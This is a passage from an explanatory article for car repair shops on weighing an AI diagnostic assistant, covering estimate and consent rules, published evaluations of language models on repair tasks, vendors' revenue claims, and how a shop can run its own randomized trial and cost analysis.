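This works well for the sedan's air filter, where the customer can compare the interval, the odometer and the last receipt. It works less well for a fault. A photo can show a leaking hose or a worn pad beside a gauge, but a bad starter motor looks much like a good one, and the garages that missed Schneider's loose cable would have had no reason to photograph it. For the misfire, the useful evidence is the test result showing that the fault moved to cylinder 3 with the coil. Even with a genuine photo of a worn part, the customer can't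 tell whether the wear is acceptable unless the shop gives the limit.

Kerschbamer and colleagues sent undercover customers to German computer repair shops with machines that had an easily repaired fault. Online ratings helped customers find shops that did good work at reasonable prices, but customers who mentioned a diagnosis they had found online paid more on average. The study didn't cover car repair, but drivers should probably ask for the shop's diagnosis before offering their own.

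Reputation helps most when customers can see the result. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, a study of California emission inspections, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. This gives stations a strong incentive to pass cars, including some that should fail. It's harder for customers to tell whether a shop was right about their transmission fluid.

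None of these experiments tested digital inspections or AI recommendations, so the claim that these tools reduce overselling is based on reasoning alone. A shop can make its advice easier to check by sorting the estimate into work on the carmaker's schedule, work that a measurement or test supports, and work that the shop recommends from experience. The last group may include good advice, but the customer should know which group each item, such as a $200 fluid service, belongs to.

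### Written estimates and the customer's consent

California customers are entitled to an estimate before work starts and clear explanations of the repairs, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair. Section 9884.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a written estimate of the parts and labor for a specific job. The shop can't begin work or charge for anything until the customer authorizes it.

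Diagnosis counts as work, so the advisor might first get approval for one hour of diagnosis on the sedan at $150. If the technician has to take something apart to find the fault, the estimate for that step must include the cost of putting it back together.

Once the coil swap has identified the fault, the advisor writes an estimate for the repair, say $390 for a coil and plugs. If the technician then finds oil in the spark plug well, and a new gasket would add $280, the shop needs the customer's consent before doing the extra work. The customer can consent orally or in writing, including by email. If the customer consents by phone, the advisor has to record the date, the time, the name of the person who agreed and the number called, along with the extra parts and labor and their total cost.

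The same applies to an AI-drafted estimate. If the draft priced a coil for the wrong engine and the right one costs $60 more, the advisor has to call the customer. An overdue service needs its own approval, so a customer who agreed to the coil hasn't agreed to the transmission fluid that Mastertech listed below it. If the customer postpones the fluid service, the advisor should record that decision and leave the service out of the authorized total.

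When they authorize the work, customers in California can also ask for their old parts back, except for parts the shop must return to a supplier. A customer who doubts the diagnosis can take the old coil to another mechanic.

A shop that ignores the rules risks an unpaid bill, and customers can also complain to the Bureau, which has closed some shops of one chain over unnecessary work and overcharging, as Rasch and Waibel note. Other states have their own rules, and some require a written estimate only above a certain price. Shops there should check with their state's regulator before setting up an approval process around the software.

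## Measuring whether the tool works and pays

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Mastertech. AutoVitals promises on its product page that shops will "diagnose vehicles faster", but gives no times or error rates. A shop can judge the tool only from research on similar tools, sellers' claims and its own records.

The ideal study would give technicians real cars with real faults, let them use the tool on a random half, and check whether the repairs worked. None of the studies below did that.

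### What researchers have tested

Exam questions are the easiest test to run. Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi (2025) trained a small model on car repair text and tested it on 876 multiple-choice questions from practice materials for the ASE mechanic certification exams (*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*). It got 45.3% right, and the best of the other models got 46.9%. Guessing would get about 25%, and an early version of Hitachi's model that answered C to 868 of the questions got 23.5%.

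The team then put the answer options into ordinary sentences and made the models write out an answer instead of picking a letter. The score of Hitachi's model fell to 38.3%. A technician's question to the Mastertech chat is harder still, because it comes with no options. But every model in the study was far smaller than those behind the best current chatbots, so the scores probably understate what a new product can do. The exam format also differs from repair work. ASE's *Automobile & Light Truck Certification Tests* describes the exams as a measure of technicians' knowledge of job-related skills, and an exam question supplies the readings that a technician would have to take from the car.

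*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, 2026) used sensor recordings from a test rig that connects control hardware to a simulated vehicle. The rig ran a gasoline engine with six kinds of deliberate fault. Abboush adapted four families of small models to the task, and the smallest model matched the largest at 81.6% accuracy. The task differs from diagnosing the sedan's misfire because the models only had to choose from a short list of faults they had been trained to recognize, while a real car might have a fault that isn't on the list, such as a corroded connector. AutoVitals also doesn't mention live sensor data for Mastertech.

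Matching a driver's description to a fault is closer to what the Mastertech chat does. *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Lukens, Bishof and colleagues) tests this with a 1998 US Army truck manual that lists 224 malfunctions. It compares a language model alone, a language model with a search of the manual, and the search alone. The search alone did better than the language models at picking the right entry from the manual's list. In the chat version, the models had trouble linking the driver's observation to the manual's fault codes.

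The result may overstate how well the search works. A language model wrote the drivers' observations after being given the manual's text, so they probably shared more words with the manual than a real customer's complaint would. Still, the result is a good reason to compare Mastertech with the repair information service a shop already has, rather than with no service at all.

Scoring is a problem in much of this research. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) scores AI-written corrective actions for repair claims by how close they are in meaning to reference answers. A specially trained small model scored higher than five commercial models, including GPT-5.2. But such a measure treats "replace the coil on cylinder 2" and "replace the coil on cylinder 3" as almost identical, even though only one of them fixes the sedan. According to earlier research cited in *From Ambiguous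 Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on self-driving haulage trucks, text-similarity scores can rank models against each other, but human experts still have to judge whether a diagnosis is correct. The paper also argues that failures in these trucks are too rare and varied to solve by looking up old tickets. Mastertech's pool could have the same problem with an unusual car.

The study with the most realistic questions covers phones, computers and data recovery rather than cars. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) paired 991 questions from Reddit with solutions written by experts. GPT-5.4 did best of six models, but all six had significant failures in reasoning about specific hardware, deciding what to try first and troubleshooting safely. Some data recovery advice put the data at risk before securing it. The models answered without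 a library of repair documents, and such a library is the main thing Mastertech adds.

Other studies test one part of the job:

- Reading manuals. *Less Is More* (2026) poses questions that combine a photo with information from two manuals, such as how to use a holding tool to remove a camshaft adjuster. A second language model marks the answers, so nobody tries the procedure on an engine.
- Finding the right source. Motiyani, Kumar and Kasturi (2026), in *Domain-Specific Query Understanding for Automotive Applications*, work for Predii, Kasturi's company. They tested whether software could tell "replace brake pads", a request for a parts list, from "how to replace brake pads", a request for a procedure. Splitting the task into two steps made it faster and more accurate, but a question can reach the right source and still get a bad diagnosis.
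- Passing on warnings. Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026), in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, report on a contest in which four testing tools looked for questions that made a car-manual assistant leave out the manual's warnings. A shop can copy the idea by asking Mastertech for a few procedures with serious warnings, such as airbag removal, and checking that the warnings appear.

Journalists have covered some more favorable tests of general chatbots. Scrap Car Comparison, a British vehicle-recycling company, asked ChatGPT, Google AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot about common car problems. WhichCar reports that one workshop manager graded the answers for safety, legality, accuracy and usefulness, and was "very surprised" by how good they were. In Garage Talk's *Can we trust AI with car repair diagnosis and advice?*, a London mechanic found ChatGPT's answers about grinding gears and knocking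 sounds "broadly accurate". Both men judged whether the advice was sensible, but had no car on which to check whether it was right.

Research papers on AI diagnosis can also be vague. The abstract of *AI-Driven Diagnostic System for Vehicles* (Sasikala, Swathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that takes a car's details and symptoms and returns causes and repairs. It promises better accuracy and efficiency but gives no figures.

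Shops care about how well technicians do with the tool, and there is some evidence on that from other kinds of maintenance. Lukens and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Löwhagen, Schwendener and Netland that found AI assistants helped less experienced technicians. That fits Scott Brown's view that apprentices have the most to gain. It is still unclear whether the same is true of Mastertech in a car shop.

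### Sellers' revenue claims

AutoVitals claimed in 2019 that its products often raise annual revenue by 25 to 100%, but it was referring to its inspection and workflow software, not Mastertech. The company presumably compared each shop's revenue before and after the shop bought the software.

A shop's revenue can rise 25% without new software. If a shop raises its prices by 10% and a new technician lets it do 15% more work, revenue grows by 26.5%. Revenue also rises 25% if a shop buys software after a bad year at $800,000 and then returns to its usual $1 million. The word "often" also leaves out the shops that saw no increase, including any that cancelled.

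More recently, in a review of 2025, AutoVitals reported that shops had sent customers 2.9 million inspections, "ultimately leading to 3.1 billion in revenue". That is about $1,070 per inspection. But the $3.1 billion is the shops' total revenue, not an increase, so it includes work that customers would have bought anyway, such as a new battery for a car that won't start.

Competitors make similar claims. Tekmetric reports that The KAR Shop's average repair order rose from $399 to $699 after it adopted Tekmetric's software. The shop's representative credited the software, but also "us just doing a better job and being educated". Tekmetric also reports that the average at Metro Motor, a group of 19 shops, rose from about $450 to $800, which Metro Motor attributes to digital inspections and clear communication with customers. Neither account has a comparison group, and a seller is unlikely to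 write up a customer whose sales fell.

AutoLeap's *Up to 30% Revenue Increase* cites customers who reported "up to a 30% increase in revenue on average", but 30% can't be both the maximum and the average. Claims about diagnosis are often even vaguer. In March 2026, the Swedish parts distributor Meko announced an AI service meant to make diagnosis faster and more accurate, based on a decade of repairs at its workshops. S&P Global describes the service but doesn't report how much faster or more accurate it makes diagnosis.

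AutoVitals could produce much better evidence by offering Mastertech to a random half of the shops that want it, having the rest wait six months, and comparing the two groups during that time. Both groups would then have about the same share of shops that are growing or have just raised their prices.

### A trial a shop can run

A single shop can do something similar with its own diagnostic jobs. The service advisor first decides whether a job counts as diagnostic, then opens the next envelope from a shuffled stack to see whether the technician may use Mastertech. An advisor who opened the envelope first might unintentionally send the hard cases to the tool. Alternating between jobs with and without the tool has the same weakness, because everyone knows which kind comes next.

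Each technician should have a separate stack with equal numbers of both kinds of envelope. Otherwise the best technician might happen to get most of the Mastertech jobs. In both groups, technicians can still use their usual repair information and scan tools and consult colleagues, so the trial measures what Mastertech adds to these resources.

A technician who gets stuck on a job assigned to be done without Mastertech should open it if needed rather than keep the customer waiting. The shop records the exception but counts the job in its original group. It does the same if a technician never opens the tool on a job where it was allowed. If the shop instead grouped jobs by actual use, and technicians opened Mastertech only for the worst faults, the tool would appear to cause long diagnoses.

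The table lists what to record. The time limits are suggestions, but the shop should fix them before the first job.

| Measure | How to record it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnosis | Minutes of work until a test confirms the cause, without waits for parts or approval | A technician stops the clock at a guess |
| First-time fix | The fault is gone after the first repair, and the customer confirms this by phone 30 days later | Some customers don't answer; record these as unknown |
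| Comeback | The car returns within 90 days with the same complaint | Misses customers who went to another shop |
| Declined work | Dollar value and the customer's reason | The customer may agree but lack the money |
| Unnecessary work | A senior technician who doesn't know the group checks whether a test or measurement supports each repair | Poor notes can make good work look unnecessary |

Declined work is the hardest measure to interpret. Tekmetric argues that a customer may turn down a $900 brake job because it came up during a bad week, and that no credible industry figure exists for how much declined work customers later come back for. A drop in declined work could mean the recommendations got better, or that the advisor got pushier.

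The shop should choose one main measure in advance, preferably first-time fixes. If the tool has no effect and the shop tests five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

Some learning will carry over between the groups. A technician who learns a good test from Mastertech on Monday can use it without Mastertech on Wednesday. This makes the tool look less useful than it is, so a small difference between the groups doesn't prove that the tool has no value.

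### How many jobs it takes

Suppose the shop now fixes 80% of diagnostic jobs the first time and hopes for 90% with Mastertech. The standard approach accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). These two choices give the multiplier 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of jobs needed in each group is then about:

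2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.80)² = 196

The first set of brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the square of the improvement. The two groups need 392 jobs in total. At 60 diagnostic jobs a month, that takes about six and a half months, plus another month for the last phone calls. If 10% of customers can't be reached, the shop needs about 218 jobs in each group.

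Because the improvement is squared, smaller effects take far longer to detect. The figures below are approximate.

| First-time fixes rise from 80% to | Jobs in each group | Months at 60 jobs a month | Months at 20 jobs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 902 | 30 | 90 |
| 90% | 196 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 95% | 73 | 2.4 | 7 |

A shop with 60 jobs a month can test for a 10-point improvement within a 12-month AutoVitals contract and still give notice in time. It can't realistically detect a 5-point improvement, even though that would mean three fewer failed repairs a month.

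The owner should wait for the planned number of jobs before deciding whether Mastertech helps. If the owner checks the results every week and stops as soon as Mastertech is ahead by a convincing margin, the risk of wrongly concluding that it helps will be well above 5%. However, if the chat gives a dangerous torque figure, the shop should stop relying on it for specifications that day.

Shops can also pool their jobs if they all use the same definitions and each shop draws its own envelopes. Twenty shops with 60 jobs a month each would reach 392 jobs in about ten days. AutoVitals has enough customers to organize this.

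### What a smaller shop can learn sooner

Measuring diagnosis time won't help a small shop much, because the times vary widely. If their standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is 30 minutes, detecting a 10-minute saving requires about 141 jobs in each of two groups. At 20 jobs a month, those 282 jobs would take about 14 months.

Testing the tool on old jobs is faster. The shop picks 30 past repairs in which a test proved the cause, gives Mastertech the original complaint and codes, and counts how often the real cause is among its first three suggestions. The shop then does the same with its current repair information service. Using the same 30 repairs for both tools ensures that neither gets easier cars.

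This has to happen before Mastertech can read the shop's repair orders, because otherwise the software might find the old order with the answer in it. A demonstration account without access to the shop's records would be ideal. Even then, 30 jobs give only a rough answer. If the cause is on the list for 24 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

A shop can find some problems much sooner than it can measure an average improvement. A technician can ask for 30 specifications and check each one against the carmaker's page. One invented torque figure is enough reason to require that technicians check every number from the chat before using it. Even if all 30 answers are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

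The advisor can test the maintenance list the same way, by asking customers about the next 30 services it marks as overdue. If customers have receipts from another garage for nine of those services, the list needs checking before the shop sends texts based on it.

The shop should also count how often technicians open the tool after the first month. If three technicians opened it only twice last week, the owner can decide whether to renew without running a trial.

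### When the subscription pays for itself

If Mastertech saves 10 minutes on each of 60 diagnostic jobs a month, the shop saves 10 hours. If it can sell half of those hours as other repair work at $150 an hour, it takes in an extra $750 a month.

The $750 is revenue, so the shop still has to subtract the subscription and any added costs. The table uses the earlier invented price of $200 a month. It also assumes that the shop pays flat-rate technicians $40 for every extra hour it sells. Technicians on a fixed wage cost the same whether or not the shop sells extra hours.

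| Hours resold | Extra revenue | Left after the fee, fixed wage | Left after the fee, flat-rate pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$200 | −$200 |
| 2.5 | $375 | $175 | $75 |
| 5 | $750 | $550 | $350 |
| 10 | $1,500 | $1,300 | $900 |

With fixed wages, the shop breaks even when it sells about 1 hour and 20 minutes of the 10 hours it saves. It can sell that time only if customers are waiting for an appointment. In a quiet shop with empty bays, the technicians finish earlier and the shop loses $200 a month. Extra repairs would usually also bring in some profit on parts, which the table leaves out.

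How the shop charges for diagnosis matters as much. The sedan's owner approved a fixed hour of diagnosis, so the shop keeps the $150 even if the technician finishes in 50 minutes. A shop that bills the actual time would charge $25 less per job, or $1,500 less a month. Selling half of the 10 saved hours would recover only $750 of that. The shop's customers would be better off, but it would need to sell all 10 hours to cover the lost revenue, and would still have to pay for the subscription.

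The 10-minute saving is only an assumption. The Institute's Leading Edge Podcast puts the saving at 4 to 5 minutes per estimate for Detect Auto, a tool that helps Shop-Ware users find maintenance that is due. But Detect Auto saves a service advisor's time, which a shop can't sell at $150 an hour. Better records also take time. If technicians spend 4 of their 10 saved minutes checking the repair and writing notes, 6 hours a month remain, and selling half of those hours brings in $450 a month.

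Fewer comebacks could make the tool pay for itself even if no hours are resold. If first-time fixes rose from 80% to 90%, the shop would have six fewer failed repairs a month. If half of those customers would have come back, and each return would have cost $80 in parts, the shop would save $240 a month in parts, slightly more than the subscription. It would also save the unpaid labor. These savings depend on an improvement that takes more than six months to confirm, so a shop shouldn't count on them when it signs up.

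### Why a higher average bill isn't enough

Sellers like to quote the average repair order because every shop management system can calculate it. In promoting Otto Notes, AutoVitals claimed that clearer explanations increase the average, but gave no figure. The average can also rise while the shop does worse. Suppose a shop has 50 oil changes at $80 and 50 repairs at $800 in a month, for an average of $440. If it loses half the oil change customers, the average rises 27% to $560, but revenue falls by $2,000.

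Good diagnosis can also lower the average. When the coil swap proves that the sedan needs a coil, the owner pays $390 for the coil and plugs. A technician who guesses might replace an injector as well, and the software would record a larger sale. Unnecessary work, which undercover tests have found at many garages, raises the average just as needed work does.

A shop can use the reviewer's results from the trial to separate the two. Suppose the average bill rises from $500 to $600, but the share supported by a test, a measurement or the carmaker's schedule falls from 90% to 75%. Customers still pay $450 for supported work, and the extra $100 is for repairs the shop can't justify.
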